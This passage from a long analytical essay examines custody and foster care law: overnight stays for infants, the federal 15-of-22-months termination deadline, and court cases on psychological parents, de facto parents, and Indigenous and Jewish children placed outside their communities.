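Batt adds a practical argument for joint custody. By his figures, mothers got custody in about 90 percent of cases, and about 80 percent of divorced mothers with custody worked outside the home, so they needed help with childcare. That is a good reason for an exhausted mother to invite the father to help, but a weaker reason to compel her, since the 1973 rule already let her accept his help whenever she wanted.

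### Overnight stays

Disagreement has been especially sharp over whether babies and toddlers should sleep at the other parent's home. In 2011 the journal *Family Court Review* published interviews with attachment researchers, most of whom opposed many or all overnight stays early in life. One of them, Alan Sroufe, thought two short visits during the week and an occasional weekend day would be plenty. Ludolph (2012), a psychologist who often evaluates families for custody courts, replied in *The Special Issue on Attachment* that no convincing research supported such limits.

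Ludolph found only a handful of studies on overnight stays, with conflicting conclusions. Solomon and George recommended limiting overnight stays in 1999 but acknowledged problems with their methods. A 2010 study by Altenhofen and colleagues found no harm, though Ludolph thought its methods were equally poor. Most of the researchers relied on mothers for information about fathers, used unsuitable or nonstandard measures, and collected little or no data on babies' attachments to their fathers. Marsha Pruett and colleagues did better in 2004, interviewing fathers too and using standard measures.

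Ludolph does not distinguish parents who chose overnight stays from those under a court order, and she recommends the stays for parents who communicate and get on reasonably well. Her review is therefore a good argument against a general ban on overnight stays, but it does not show that a judge should impose them on parents in bitter conflict.

She also describes a short visit in which a father leaves work at five, collects a tired and hungry baby, feeds her, and has perhaps half an hour with her before he must drive her back. If she stays the night, he can put her to bed, comfort her when she wakes, and take her to daycare in the morning, so the parents need not meet. Having only short visits may therefore keep a father from becoming a psychological parent.

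## What happened when foster care systems set time limits for parents?

Parents can lose their legal rights if their child stays in foster care too long, whereas a divorced father who sees his daughter only on Saturdays remains her legal father however long the arrangement lasts. In the United States, an agency must normally ask a court to terminate parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care. That rule dates from 1997, but lawyers had been trying since the mid-1970s to translate a child's sense of time into a limit in months.

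### From a sense of time to a calendar

Goldstein, Freud and Solnit set no timetable in 1973, but model statutes soon did. Taub lists ten on terminating parental rights that appeared between 1975 and 1981. Nine of them let a court end the parents' rights if the child was still away from home after a set time.

| Model statute | Limit for younger children | Limit for older children |
|---|---|---|
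| Areen's article, 1975 | 6 months (under two) | 1 year |
| Wald's article, 1976 | 6 months (under three) | 1 year |
| Portland State University model act, 1976 | 1 year | 1 year |
| American Bar Association draft, 1977 | 6 months (under three) | 1 year |
| Model Act to Free Children for Permanent Placement, 1978 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Portland State University guidelines, 1980 | 6 months (under three) | 1 year |
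| US health department model act, 1980 | 1 year | 1 year |
| National juvenile justice commission, 1980 | 6 months | 6 months |
| American Bar Association final version, 1981 | 2 years (under three) | 3 years |

All but the last draft gave the parents of a four-year-old at most one year, half of what Goldstein, Freud and Solnit allowed in 1979. The drafts also counted a child's time away from home rather than her time with one carer, so under most of them a child who kept changing foster homes could lose her legal parents even though nobody had taken their place. The drafts were more lenient towards parents in one respect, because they let parents of a child of any age keep their rights by showing that the tie was still close. The 1979 book allowed that argument only for some children over five.

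Many states passed laws setting time limits for parents of children in foster care. Hand (1996) describes a ground for terminating parental rights that depended on how long the child had been out of the parents' custody and required no proof of abuse or abandonment.

The wider policy, which social workers called permanency planning, was to move each foster child quickly into a lasting home, either with the child's parents or through adoption. Congress endorsed it in the Adoption Assistance and Child Welfare Act of 1980. The anthropologist Stack (1984) explains in *Cultural Perspectives on Child Welfare* that agencies had to write a plan for every child and make "reasonable efforts" both to avoid removing children and to return those they had removed. On paper, this covered both things Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wanted, restraint before removal and speed after it. But it is easier to count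 the months a child has spent in care than to agree on whether an agency's efforts were reasonable.

### Fifteen months out of twenty-two

The Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997 set a national deadline. According to *Freeing Children for Adoption within the Adoption and Safe Families Act Timeline*, a federal government study (Radel and Madden, 2021), Congress was worried about the growing number of foster children and the years that many of them waited.

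According to New York Courts (2018), the fifteen months start at the finding of abuse or neglect, or 60 days after the child enters care, whichever is sooner. If a boy enters care on 1 January and no finding follows within 60 days, the fifteen months end at the beginning of June the next year, about 17 months after he left home.

The agency must then file a petition, but a court still has to decide whether there are legal grounds for termination. The agency may choose not to file if a relative is caring for the child, if the family has not received the services it was supposed to get, or if there is a documented "compelling reason" why termination would not serve the child's interests. *Calculating 15 Out of 22 Months* (Administration for Children and Families, 2022) restates the rule for officials who review state agencies. Under the Administration's policy manual, a state generally has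 to apply the rule only once per child, so an agency with a valid exception at fifteen months may face no second federal deadline.

The federal limit is the same for a baby and a fourteen-year-old, even though the reason for having a deadline was that the same wait feels longer to a younger child. Some states have set shorter limits for younger children. Oklahoma, for example, set a limit of six months out of 22 for children who entered care before the age of four. By 2011, 18 states had shorter limits than the federal one, but research cited by Radel and Madden found that such laws were not in themselves associated with higher adoption rates.

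A fixed limit is hardest on parents who can't control how long their problems last. *Use of the Adoption and Safe Families Act at 15/22 Months* (Zavez, 2008) examines the limit's effect on parents in prison. A mother serving two years will miss the deadline even if she cared for her children well, unless a relative takes them or the agency finds another reason to wait. Radel and Madden report that parents with addictions also struggle to convince caseworkers and judges before the deadline that they have recovered.

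In *A Delicate Task*, Ross objects that the policy treats the passage of time as proof of parental fault. This would not have troubled Goldstein, Freud and Solnit, who thought fault was irrelevant. They justified ending a blameless parent's rights on the ground that the child had become attached to someone else, but the federal time limit applies even when the child has formed no such attachment.

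States apply the rule unevenly. Radel and Madden followed more than 200,000 children who entered care in fiscal year 2013. By September 2017, courts had terminated parental rights for 9 percent of these children in Wyoming and 44 percent in Maine. Nationally, 54 percent of the terminations came within 17 months. No research has established why states differ so much.

Radel and Madden are sceptical about exceptions to the deadline. When agencies delayed, whether or not they recorded a reason, three in four children did not go home, but one in four did. If agencies enforced the deadline strictly for 100 such children, some of the 75 who would not have gone home might be adopted sooner, but the 25 who would have gone home might lose their families. Strict enforcement makes sense only if agencies can tell the two groups apart and have adopters ready.

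### Davis's charge

Peggy Davis decided cases like these as a New York family court judge from 1980 to 1983. *Use and Abuse of the Power to Sever Family Bonds* (Davis, 1984) describes the last of them. A mother with schizophrenia had completed a difficult course of treatment because she wanted to help bring up her child. Her lawyer refused to concede, so she had to sit through four days of testimony meant to prove that she was hopelessly insane. Davis thought most parents in the mother's position had lawyers who conceded the case or put up a token defence.

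Davis's main criticism is that officials adopted only half of what Goldstein, Freud and Solnit proposed. She repeated it in 1996, writing that agencies had never closely followed their advice on whether to remove a child but had "enthusiastically embraced" their advice on what to do afterwards.

She supports the second half with figures from New York courts, which reported 92 terminations in 1968, 857 in 1977, 1,898 in 1978 and 1,719 in 1980. She called these "termination dispositions" in her earlier article, so they may include some cases that parents won, but that could hardly account for an almost nineteenfold increase. The evidence for the first half is thinner. Davis relied on the breadth of the laws, the professional literature and her own experience in court. Taub reported in 1984 that the number of foster children had fallen in Connecticut and New Jersey, but nobody knew whether agencies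 were removing fewer children or discharging more.

Many of the children whom courts freed for adoption did not find adoptive parents. Davis cites Guggenheim's count of children in two states who had no legal parents and were still waiting to be adopted. In Michigan the number rose from about 1,700 in 1986 to 3,030 in 1992. In New York it rose from 648 in 1987 to 2,383 in 1991. Some of these children may have been only weeks from adoption, and a busier system will always have more children waiting. But Guggenheim also found that adoptions were not keeping pace with the number of eligible children.

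If nobody adopts a child, terminating parental rights takes away one family without providing another. Davis found no evidence that termination helped such children. In 1984 she cited a small study by Borgman, who concluded that involuntary termination seemed to cause children more serious problems than it solved. Adoptions in that study tended to succeed when the biological parents consented and the child already knew the home. Davis also cited the Oregon Project, an influential early test of permanency planning. It found that how well children were doing depended on whether the placement felt permanent, and very little on their legal status. That finding supports Goldstein's story about the girl who already had a home when her caseworker went looking for adopters.

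Bush and Goldman studied older foster children and found that 56 percent of those least likely to go home didn't want to be adopted, most often because they wanted to keep a tie with their biological family.

The federal government now counts children as "legally free" once courts have terminated the rights of all their parents. The Children's Bureau's *AFCARS Dashboard* gives preliminary figures for fiscal year 2025.

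| Children in the United States, fiscal year 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| In foster care on 30 September | 331,747 |
| Legally free on 30 September | 46,308 |
| Legally free with a plan for adoption | 32,160 |
| Left care through adoption during the year | 43,380 |
| Left care through guardianship during the year | 17,702 |
| Left care by reaching adulthood or legal independence | 15,030 |

About 14,000 legally free children therefore had no adoption plan, including 6,727 for whom the agency had not yet recorded any plan. The Children's Bureau warns that states are still learning to report plans and terminations accurately. Older children appear much less likely to be adopted. Young people aged 11 or over made up 45 percent of those who were legally free but only 19 percent of those who were adopted. The number of legally free children has fallen from 66,846 in 2020, although a change in reporting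 in 2023 makes the comparison inexact. Annual adoptions have also fallen.

The deadline hasn't made adoption quick, either. About 71 percent of the children adopted in 2025 had been in care for more than two years. According to the National Council for Adoption's *Foster care and adoption statistics*, more than half of the children with a plan for adoption in 2024 were still waiting for the termination process to finish. Some children have a family ready to adopt them but must wait for the court, while others lose their legal parents too early, when there is no one in line to adopt them.

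### The cost to poor and minority families

Guggenheim complained that courts had used the theory to end parent-child relationships only among the poor. He pointed out that the legal test changes once parent and child are apart. The law presumes that a parent is fit while the two live together, but after separation many professionals ask only what would be best for the child. A poor mother who asks an agency to care for her son while she is in hospital may therefore lose the presumption that she is fit.

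David Fanshel, who had followed the 624 New York foster children and later testified for mothers facing termination, objected to what he called the parent's "disappearing act". Fanshel (1984) reports in *Urging Restraint in Terminating the Rights of Parents* that more than 40 percent of New York City's 28,000 foster children no longer saw their parents. When foster parents complained that a child soiled himself after his mother's visits, agencies very often stopped the visits. Fanshel suspected that a child might find it easier to see his mother drunk than to wonder why she had vanished, but he offered no measurements to support this.

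Stack blamed how governments spent money. Many states paid much more to keep a child in foster care than they gave a family on welfare, and sometimes a child could get help only after removal. She also thought caseworkers misread families in which relatives shared the care.

Recent figures suggest that the racial disparity now arises mainly when children enter care. In 2025 agencies placed 3.87 of every 1,000 Black children in foster care, compared with 2.04 of every 1,000 white children. But Radel and Madden found that courts terminated parental rights within five years for 21.5 percent of Black children who entered care and 27.1 percent of white children who did. If those shares still held, the 2025 entries would lead to about 0.83 terminations per 1,000 Black children and 0.55 per 1,000 white children. The termination rate would still be higher for Black children because agencies remove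 them from home more often. The 1979 limits on intervention were meant to apply to these removals.

Goldstein likened the theory to a paring knife and replied that the "experiment on poor families" had begun long before his books, which were meant to restrain it. He also thought the state should help poor families financially before it considered removing their children. Fanshel accepted part of this defence, writing that the three authors were not responsible for others applying their theory in a simplified way.

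The two sides still disagreed about what to do after a long separation. Fanshel gave the example of a mother who spends two years in a mental hospital while her child becomes attached to a foster carer. When Solnit and Fanshel (1984) discussed such cases, Solnit suggested Goldstein's remedy of compensating the mother and leaving the child with the foster carer. Compensation would not address Fanshel's worry that the child would grow up without knowing the mother.

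Goldstein's demand for money first has gained support. Alstott and colleagues combine protection of psychological parents with a duty on the state to provide the material conditions for raising children. In September 2026, United Family Advocates (2026) proposed a federal grant to help families before a crisis, without requiring them to enter the child welfare system. The coalition attributes the vast majority of removals to poverty rather than abuse. Federal records support only part of that claim. In 2025, agencies recorded physical abuse in 13 percent of foster care entries and sexual abuse in 4 percent, but they also recorded drug use by a carer in 29 percent, and financial help alone does not treat addiction.

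Politicians and judges have also begun to question removals and terminations of parental rights. *How a push to protect parental rights is reshaping Texas' foster care* (Langford, 2026) reports that Texas voters approved a parental rights amendment in 2025, and that the state's Supreme Court pushed back against the child welfare agency in two termination cases in June 2026. *Parental rights bill targets funding of state child welfare programs* (Talamonti, 2026) describes a bill in Congress from Mary Miller, an Illinois Republican, intended to stop officials from using federally funded programmes to separate families.

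### Can a proposal be blamed for being half adopted?

Davis wrote in 1984 that nobody could judge the complete system that Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wanted, because it "exists nowhere". She instead criticized permanency planning built on "selective acceptance" of their work.

This defence succeeds for children left without legal parents. The 1979 book warned against a policy that "favors adoption for adoption's sake" and opposed taking children from capable foster parents who wanted to keep them. An agency acted against the theory if it ended a boy's legal tie to his mother when nobody was ready to adopt him.

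The defence is weaker when a child has found a new psychological parent after a removal that should never have happened. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wanted courts to protect that new tie anyway. They did not make the time limits depend on proof that the original removal had met their strict grounds, so a legislature could adopt the time limits and ignore the limits on removal, and the time limits would still work.

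The order of publication made this more likely. The book on when to intervene appeared in 1979, six years after the book on placement. By then New York's termination cases had multiplied, and at least four of the model statutes with time limits were in print. Agencies also had an obvious reason to prefer termination, which helped them close old cases, to limits on removal, which reduced their power. Goldstein and his co-authors expected officials to behave badly, so they might have foreseen this.

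But they don't deserve all the blame. Legislators were already worried about children who spent years in foster care, and Wald had his own reasons for time limits, including fewer moves and a better chance of adoption. In *Law, Science, and History*, Davis (1988) credits the theory with a "significant, albeit incomplete" restructuring of child placement law, which seems a fair estimate of its influence.

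### A permanent home without a permanent break

Guggenheim wanted courts to show the same restraint after a separation as before it, and to terminate parental rights only when almost everyone agreed that they should. Taub understood him to favour returning nearly all removed children, even after a long time. But Guggenheim's article leaves open who should bear the burden of proof after a separation, and whether a child's progress in a foster home should count against return.

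His test would protect parents from a single caseworker's prejudice or a fashionable theory. He recalled that from the 1930s to the 1960s most experts told adoptive parents to hide the adoption from the child, advice that later experts rejected. But people rarely agree about a contested termination. If the court then neither ends the parent's rights nor sends the child home, the child stays in temporary care, which the deadlines were meant to prevent.

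Another option is guardianship, in which the guardian has custody and makes the everyday decisions, but the parents keep their legal tie to the child and may be able to visit. It suits a girl who needs to stay with her aunt but still wants to see her mother. Of the 17,702 children who left foster care for guardianship in 2025, 82 percent had been living with relatives or other kin. Guardianship may be less secure than adoption if the parents can go back to court, though the Oregon findings suggest that a child who feels settled may do just as well.

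In an open adoption, the adoptive parents have full legal status but the child stays in touch with the birth family. Davis traces the older, closed form to agencies that found babies for childless couples. The law made the new family look like a biological one, and the birth parents underwent a "civil death". This may have suited couples who wanted to hide the adoption and unmarried mothers who feared disgrace, but it makes less sense for a ten-year-old who remembers her mother. Courts were trying alternatives by the early 1980s. In 1982 a Bronx judge approved a boy's adoption but gave his birth siblings the right to visit him. In an earlier New York case, a court refused an open adoption because the mother had neglected the child.

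Goldstein did not object to voluntary contact after termination but, as with visits after divorce, did not want courts to enforce it. Garrison (1996), in *Parent’s Rights vs. Children’s Interests*, notes that children's advocates were less consistent, since they generally wanted the law to protect children's relationships but wanted faster and easier termination for foster children.

ABC News' *New Washington, DC, bill would allow foster youths to select their own* (July 2026) reported on a proposal to let young people in foster care choose their own legal families. Current and former foster youths helped shape the proposal.

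## Should a long-term carer outrank the birth family, kin and culture?

When a birth parent and a long-term carer both want a child, a court has to decide whether years of care can outweigh the birth tie. American courts once treated a carer's love for a child as a problem. In *In re Jewish Child Care Ass'n* (1959), a New York couple named Sanders fought to keep Laura Neuberger, who was about five and a half and had lived with them for about four and a half years. New York's highest court let the foster care agency remove her because the couple had become too emotionally involved with her.

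Goldstein, Freud and Solnit reversed this reasoning. They argued that if the person who cares for a child every day is her psychological parent, the strength of their tie is the best reason to leave her where she is. Foster parents, stepparents and family friends could now go to court with a theory to support their grievances.

Judges soon began to read the theory into older legal tests. Some states let an outsider take custody from a parent only if living with the parent would be detrimental to the child. Taub found that some courts saw detriment whenever a move would break the child's tie to the outsider. In some states, a court could even find a parent unfit for having let the child become attached to a foster parent, whatever the reason.

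In a 1983 New Jersey case, a judge ended the parental rights of two people with intellectual disabilities, finding that their daughter had bonded with her foster parents and that returning her would harm her learning. If courts compare the two homes in this way, parents with intellectual disabilities would lose to almost any capable foster family.

### Foster parents at the Supreme Court

In *Smith v. Organization of Foster Families for Equality & Reform* (1977), New York foster parents used the theory to claim a constitutional right. They argued that after a year together they and the child were a "psychological family", which an agency should not break up without first holding a full hearing. They based this claim on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take away a person's liberty without due process, usually including a hearing. They also relied on *Beyond the Best Interests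 of the Child*. Joseph and Sonja Goldstein joined a brief supporting them, and Martin Guggenheim, who later criticised the theory, was one of the lawyers on the foster parents' brief.

The families in the case show why the question was difficult. Madeleine Smith had cared for a brother and sister since 1970, and their mother had not been in contact during that time. The agency wanted to move them because it thought Smith's arthritis prevented her from looking after them properly. Another couple, the Lhotans, were fostering four sisters. The agency planned to return the younger two to their mother and move the older two to a different foster home, apparently because it thought the Lhotans' attachment to the girls was making a return harder. State courts sent all four girls home, and lawyers told the Supreme Court that the girls were adjusting successfully.

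Several mothers joined the case to oppose the foster parents. Naomi Rodriguez, who was blind, had placed her newborn son in care in 1973 because of trouble in her marriage. She asked for him back three months later. The agency resisted, apparently because of her blindness, and she did not win him back for another three years. Under the time limits Goldstein, Freud and Solnit proposed in 1979, a foster family that had kept him throughout would have gained the stronger claim after one year.

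A lower court had ruled that these foster children were entitled to a hearing before any move, including one back to their parents. All nine justices voted to reverse. The majority accepted that a child who entered a foster home as a baby and stayed for years could love her foster parents as other children love their parents. But it noted that a foster family exists because of a contract with the state, and that the birth parent gave up the child on the understanding that the child could return. Any right the foster family had was therefore much weaker when the agency wanted to send the child home.

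The U.S. Supreme Court held that New York's procedures were good enough even if foster families have a protected liberty, without deciding whether they do. In New York City, foster parents could already demand a hearing before a child moved to another foster home, but only 26 asked for one in about two years, while the city made roughly 5,600 transfers. The majority concluded that automatic hearings would achieve little. Some foster parents had requested the move, but others may have been afraid of offending the agency, and the figures can't show how many were.

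The majority called the 1973 book "indeed controversial" and said the case did not depend on any particular psychological theory, but it still cited the book against the foster parents. They wanted protection after one year, while a New York law gave a right to a court hearing after eighteen months. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit had written that the time a child needs to form a tie depends on age and earlier attachments, so the majority saw no reason to prefer twelve months to eighteen.

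### Gina Marie Bennett

New York's highest court had considered a similar conflict nine months earlier, in *Bennett v. Jeffreys* (1976). Joanne Bennett had given birth at 15, and her mother had pressed her to hand the baby to an older woman, Marie Jeffreys, without going through an agency. Eight years later Bennett was about to graduate from college and wanted her daughter, Gina Marie, back. Jeffreys had separated from her husband and worked as a domestic servant. The first court let Jeffreys keep the girl, but an appeal court gave her to Bennett.

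The New York Court of Appeals thought both courts had relied too much on abstract principles, and ordered a new hearing. It held that a judge may not take a child from a parent merely because someone else would do a better job. The judge must first find abandonment, unfitness, persistent neglect or some other extraordinary circumstance, which can include a long separation. If there is one, the judge may then consider what would be best for the child, but the parent's claim still carries extra weight.

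Judge Jacob Fuchsberg wanted to go further and cited Goldstein, Freud and Solnit. He thought that once a parent had brought about or accepted a child's lasting tie to someone else, the presumption in the parent's favour should disappear. The majority rejected this, writing that carers do not acquire "some sort of squatter's rights in another's child". Carers get a chance to be heard only because the child's interests require it.

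The majority also considered how the separation had come about, so a parent who had chosen it could lose custody more easily than one who had not. Goldstein thought such questions of fault were irrelevant to the child, and from a child's point of view he was right. But a court also has to consider how its ruling will affect later cases. The majority warned that judges must not reward people who take a child by kidnapping or violence and then wait, though it admitted that a child's interests might sometimes force a court to overlook even that.

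The new hearing lasted four weeks, and 26 witnesses testified. By then Gina Marie had been living with her mother for 15 months, so the judge could see how the return had gone rather than predict it. According to *Bennett v. Marrow* (1977), the appeal decision that followed, he found that Bennett had fed, clothed and housed her daughter but had not met her emotional needs, and that the girl was still mourning the carer she regarded as her mother. Gina Marie's score on an intelligence test had fallen from 113 to 84. Sally Provence, a child psychiatrist from Yale, testified that the girl was attached to her former carer as her psychological parent. The court returned Gina Marie to the carer.

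This is an example of the harm that breaking a tie can do, but one child's case cannot prove a theory. The lawsuit had continued throughout the 15 months, so the girl may have been waiting for the outcome instead of settling down. The judge had also favoured the carer the first time. His finding still deserves weight, because he had seen the girl at both hearings and described her as happy at the first.

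A New York judge was still applying *Bennett* in 2004. A father had argued that nobody could challenge his right to custody unless he had done something wrong. The judge replied that under *Bennett*, a weakened relationship between parent and child, together with other unusual circumstances, could be enough to allow a challenge.

### Stepparents and same-sex partners

Foster parents know from the start that they may have to give a child back, but a stepparent or partner who raises a child with the child's legal parent has usually not agreed to that. Taub lists a 1977 Colorado decision that gave a child to the dead mother's lesbian partner. Same-sex couples could not marry then, and often only one partner was a legal parent, so the other could lose a child she had raised from birth if the couple separated.

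Many courts responded by treating some carers as de facto parents, people who count as parents because they have acted as parents. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set out an influential test in 1995, in a dispute between two women who had separated. The carer must have lived with the child, taken on a parent's responsibilities without expecting to be paid, and done so for long enough to form a parental bond. The legal parent must also have consented to the relationship and encouraged it.

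The consent requirement partly answers the objection about squatters. Unlike a mother whose baby an agency has placed with strangers, a mother who invites her partner to become a second parent has helped create the tie she later wants to cut. The payment rule excludes most foster parents because agencies pay them, though being paid is little indication of how much a child loves them.

*Troxel v. Granville* (2000) limited states' power to order visits between a child and someone other than a parent. A Washington State law let anyone ask for visits at any time, and a judge could order them whenever they seemed best for the child. Two grandparents used it to seek more time with their dead son's daughters than the girls' mother would allow. The US Supreme Court ruled for the mother. Four justices reasoned that a judge must presume that a fit parent acts in her child's interests and must give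 her decision special weight. The Court did not say who counts as a parent, and state courts have since held that a de facto parent may have rights of her own.

Goldstein would have agreed with part of this, since he too opposed visits ordered against the wishes of the parent in charge. But he thought birth was only a starting point for deciding who the parents were. When his daughter asked whether "natural parents" should have constitutional rights even after a child had left home, he said he would agree if she dropped the word "natural".

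The law still differs from state to state. A 2017 model parentage act would make a de facto parent a full legal parent if she proves seven things, including a bond that the other parent fostered or supported. Massachusetts recognised de facto parents in a parentage law that took effect in January 2025. Texas has instead been strengthening the position of existing legal parents, for example through its 2025 parental rights amendment. A state could do both by letting more carers become legal parents and then strictly limiting interference with all legal parents. That combination would be close to what Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wanted.

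### How a theory became a fact

In the mid-1970s, the New York Coalition for Families warned that *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child* was "not a study, but a polemic", and feared that people would take its teachings "for gospel". Davis examined custody decisions in a 1987 Harvard Law Review article and argued that judges had done something similar, accepting the theory as a general truth about children, often without testing it as they would other evidence.

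Lawyers distinguish between adjudicative and legislative facts. An adjudicative fact concerns the people in the case, such as whether a father visited his son in March. A legislative fact is a general claim that helps a court decide what the rule should be, such as whether children under five recover from losing a parent. A mother can call witnesses to prove that she visited, but she may never learn that the judge has read a book about children under five, so she may have no chance to dispute its claims.

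Oregon's appeal court grew more confident in the theory without new evidence, a pattern that Waters and Noyes had worried about. It quoted the book at length in *Ellenwood* in 1975. A year later, in a decision that Taub quotes, it recalled its earlier "belief" that one unchanging family environment was probably the most important single element in a child's development, and noted that it had quoted the book several times. A parent who wanted to dispute the theory now had to argue against the court's previous decisions as well as against three authors who were not in court.

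Davis wanted courts to reform how they take in such claims. Woolhandler (1988), in *Rethinking the Judicial Reception of Legislative Facts*, replied that the problem extends beyond one theory, because nobody can reason without general assumptions that someone could dispute. The committee that drafted the federal rules of evidence had declined to make formal rules about such assumptions for that reason. The best-known uses of legislative facts include the appendix on the harm segregation did to Black children in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954).

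Woolhandler's point applies to Goldstein's opponents too. A judge who returns a boy to his father because blood relatives usually love a child more is also relying on a legislative fact, and an older and less examined one. Demanding proof only of the newer belief would be unfair. But Davis's concern still holds. A judge can't list every assumption but can identify the one the decision will depend on and let both sides answer it. A parent might then have pointed out that the children in the early studies had often lost their whole family, rather than moved from one family to another.

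Family law now draws on psychology well beyond this theory. *The Empirical Turn in Family Law* describes courts that use research on "parental alienation syndrome" in custody suits, and agencies that use data on risk factors to predict which families need intervention.

### When many relatives share the care

The case for continuity with one carer looks weakest for children who have always had more than one. The anthropologist Carol Stack lived among poor Black families in a Midwestern city in the late 1960s, and *All Our Kin* (1974) describes how they raised children together. A child might sleep at her grandmother's, eat at her aunt's and spend a year with a cousin while her mother looked for work. Relatives had recognised duties towards her, and she knew whom she could turn to. A caseworker who saw only the changes of address could mistake this arrangement for neglect.

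Goldstein's daughter raised the example of children who move between relatives' households. He said his idea of continuity already covered them, because it protected whatever upbringing the child had come from and did not depend on any dogma about how to raise children.

That answer works as long as the child stays among her relatives. It works less well once an agency has placed her elsewhere, because the 1979 rules counted the time a child had spent with the same caretaker. Suppose a two-year-old girl has lived with her mother, an aunt and a grandmother for a few months each, and then spends a year with foster parents. The foster parents qualify as longtime caretakers and none of her relatives does, although together the relatives have cared for her for as long. Treating a group of cooperating relatives as one carer would remove this bias.

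Agencies could also weaken a child's ties to the birth family before a court weighed them against the child's ties to a foster carer. The New York Coalition for Families accused agencies of sending city children to suburban and rural foster homes that their parents could not afford to visit, often with families of a different ethnic background, and of telling children that the foster mother was their new "mommy". If this was common, a later finding that the foster mother was the psychological parent partly reflected the parents' inability to pay for visits.

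### Indigenous children in Canada

Indigenous children made up 7.7 percent of Canadian children under 14 in the 2016 census, but 52.2 percent of those in care. Choate and Tortorelli (2022) argue in *Attachment Theory* that Canadian courts have used the concepts of attachment and the psychological parent to keep many of these children away from their relatives and culture.

The leading case is *Racine v. Woods* (1983), in which Canada's Supreme Court left a First Nations girl with the couple who had been raising her, a white woman and her Métis husband. The court reasoned that the importance of a child's cultural background, compared with bonding, "abates over time". The girl later left that family and returned to her culture.

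The more recent case of *ZB* shows how the bond and the delay can combine to favour the carers. Officials took a baby from her mother at birth in January 2018 and placed her with foster parents. They did not identify her mother's extended family until early 2020, and the pandemic then made it hard for the relatives to get to know her. In November 2020 the agency told the foster parents that she would move to her relatives. The foster parents went to court the next month, when she was almost three, and the judge made them her guardians, finding that a stable placement mattered more for this child than culture.

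By then the judge may have had no good option. In another case, *MU* (2022), a child had lived with a foster mother since the age of five days and, 12 years later, openly wanted to stay. The foster mother had arranged cultural activities, but the child's First Nation argued that visiting a culture is not the same as living in it. The court left the child with the foster mother. Choate and Tortorelli read these decisions partly as a message to agencies that if culture matters, they must act on it from the start rather than ask a court to restore it years later.

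Choate and Tortorelli's strongest evidence that culture matters comes from the Sixties Scoop, in which Canadian authorities removed about 20,000 Indigenous children between the 1950s and 1980s and placed many with non-Indigenous families. In *Brown v. Canada* (2017), an Ontario court accepted uncontradicted expert evidence that losing their identity had left these children disoriented and led to psychiatric disorders, addiction, violence and suicides. By one estimate, 85 to 95 percent of Indigenous children's placements in non-Indigenous homes had broken down by the time the child was 16.

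These figures cannot isolate the effect of losing a culture, because the children had also lost their parents and many met racism or poor care. The breakdown rate would have to be compared with the rate for similar children placed among their own people. Still, the evidence contradicts the claim in *Racine* that cultural background matters less as time passes. One woman who grew up in foster care said she had her feet in two places and could never make sense of who she was. An infant may show no sign of such a loss, so a judge who relies on short-term predictions would miss it.

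Choate and Tortorelli are less convincing when they argue that a securely attached child can manage a move to relatives because she could manage a move to adoptive parents. Some children can manage both moves, but Forslund and colleagues found that a child's trust in one adult does not simply transfer to another. Choate and Tortorelli's criticism of the single-carer theory applies more to the judges than to current research, which accepts that children can have several attachments. They also accept placement outside the culture when a placement within it would carry greater risks. Their case is best read as an argument for finding relatives in the first weeks, when the child has least to lose by moving.

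### Bonds formed in the wrong home

The United States tried to address the same problem with the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978, after surveys in the 1970s suggested that agencies and courts had separated 25 to 35 percent of Native American children from their families. The Act gave tribes a role in these cases and required courts to place children with relatives first, then with other members of the tribe or other Native families, unless there was good cause to do otherwise.

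Foster parents often argue that the child's attachment to them is good cause to depart from the Act's order of preference. Federal rules issued in 2016 limit this argument. If an agency broke the Act by placing a child in the wrong home, a court may not depart from the order solely because of the ordinary bond that has grown there. Otherwise an agency could violate the Act and then use the resulting bond to justify the placement, which is the incentive Guggenheim complained about. But the rule also means that a child may have to leave people she loves because of an official's mistake.

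A tribe may also decide that the child should stay with the long-term carer. In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that a Choctaw court in Mississippi should have decided the adoption of twins who had by then lived with a non-Native family for three years. The Court acknowledged that a move might cause pain but said the decision was not its to make. The Choctaw court left the twins with their adoptive mother, giving a good deal of weight to continuity. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the Indian Child Welfare Act against claims that Congress had no power to pass it, but left open whether the Act's preferences discriminate by race.

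### A Norwegian adoption

In *Strand Lobben*, the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a boy whom Norwegian authorities had taken from his mother when he was about three weeks old because they thought she could not meet his basic needs. A court later limited her to four two-hour visits a year. When he was three, the authorities let his foster parents adopt him against her wishes. By then she had married and had a daughter, who lived with her.

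In 2019 the Court ruled by 13 votes to 4 that Norway had violated the right to family life. It said the authorities had not seriously tried to reunite mother and son, and had judged her on a few short visits without a new expert report. Dalgaard and colleagues describe a wider pattern in such cases, in which officials restrict a parent's access to a child and then approve an adoption because the two have no emotional bond. The Court held that authorities may not rely on the lack of a bond if they have failed in their duty to reunite the family.

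The Court repeated that after a long time in care, a child's interest in not having his family life changed again may outweigh his parents' interest in getting him back, so the judgment did not make biological ties decisive. The ruling also did not undo the adoption. The boy stayed with his adoptive family and his mother received compensation, which is very nearly what Goldstein proposed for wrongful removals. Unlike Goldstein, the Court also told governments what they had to do while a return was still possible.

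### The hidden children

During the Second World War, Jewish parents in the Netherlands hid their children, sometimes as babies, with non-Jewish families, and by 1945 some of the children remembered no other parents. Surviving parents generally got their children back. But many children had lost both parents, and a government commission decided where these orphans should live. Jewish organisations wanted them to grow up as Jews, while others gave more weight to their ties to the families that had saved them. Several hundred orphans stayed with non-Jewish families.

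Suppose a Jewish couple in the Netherlands hid their one-year-old daughter with foster parents during the Nazi occupation and were then murdered. She is now five, and an uncle who survived the camps wants to raise her. By the 1973 definition, her foster parents are her psychological parents and she should stay with them. The usual worries about rewarding a carer hardly apply, because they risked their lives for her and letting them keep her would not encourage others to take in children to win custody. But the Nazis had killed about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, and for the survivors each child who grew up outside the community was a further loss.

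When asked about the Dutch example, Goldstein insisted only that a society that puts other values above a child's well-being should not claim to be acting in the child's best interests. He did not say whether he would support such a policy.

This is a useful demand for honesty, but it assumes that belonging to her people is not one of the girl's own interests. The testimony from Canada suggests that it can be. At 20 she may care more about having her parents' language and religion, and relatives who remember them, than about having been spared a painful year at five. Goldstein would object that nobody can predict this about one child. That is true, but leaving her where she is also relies on a guess about how she will feel later.

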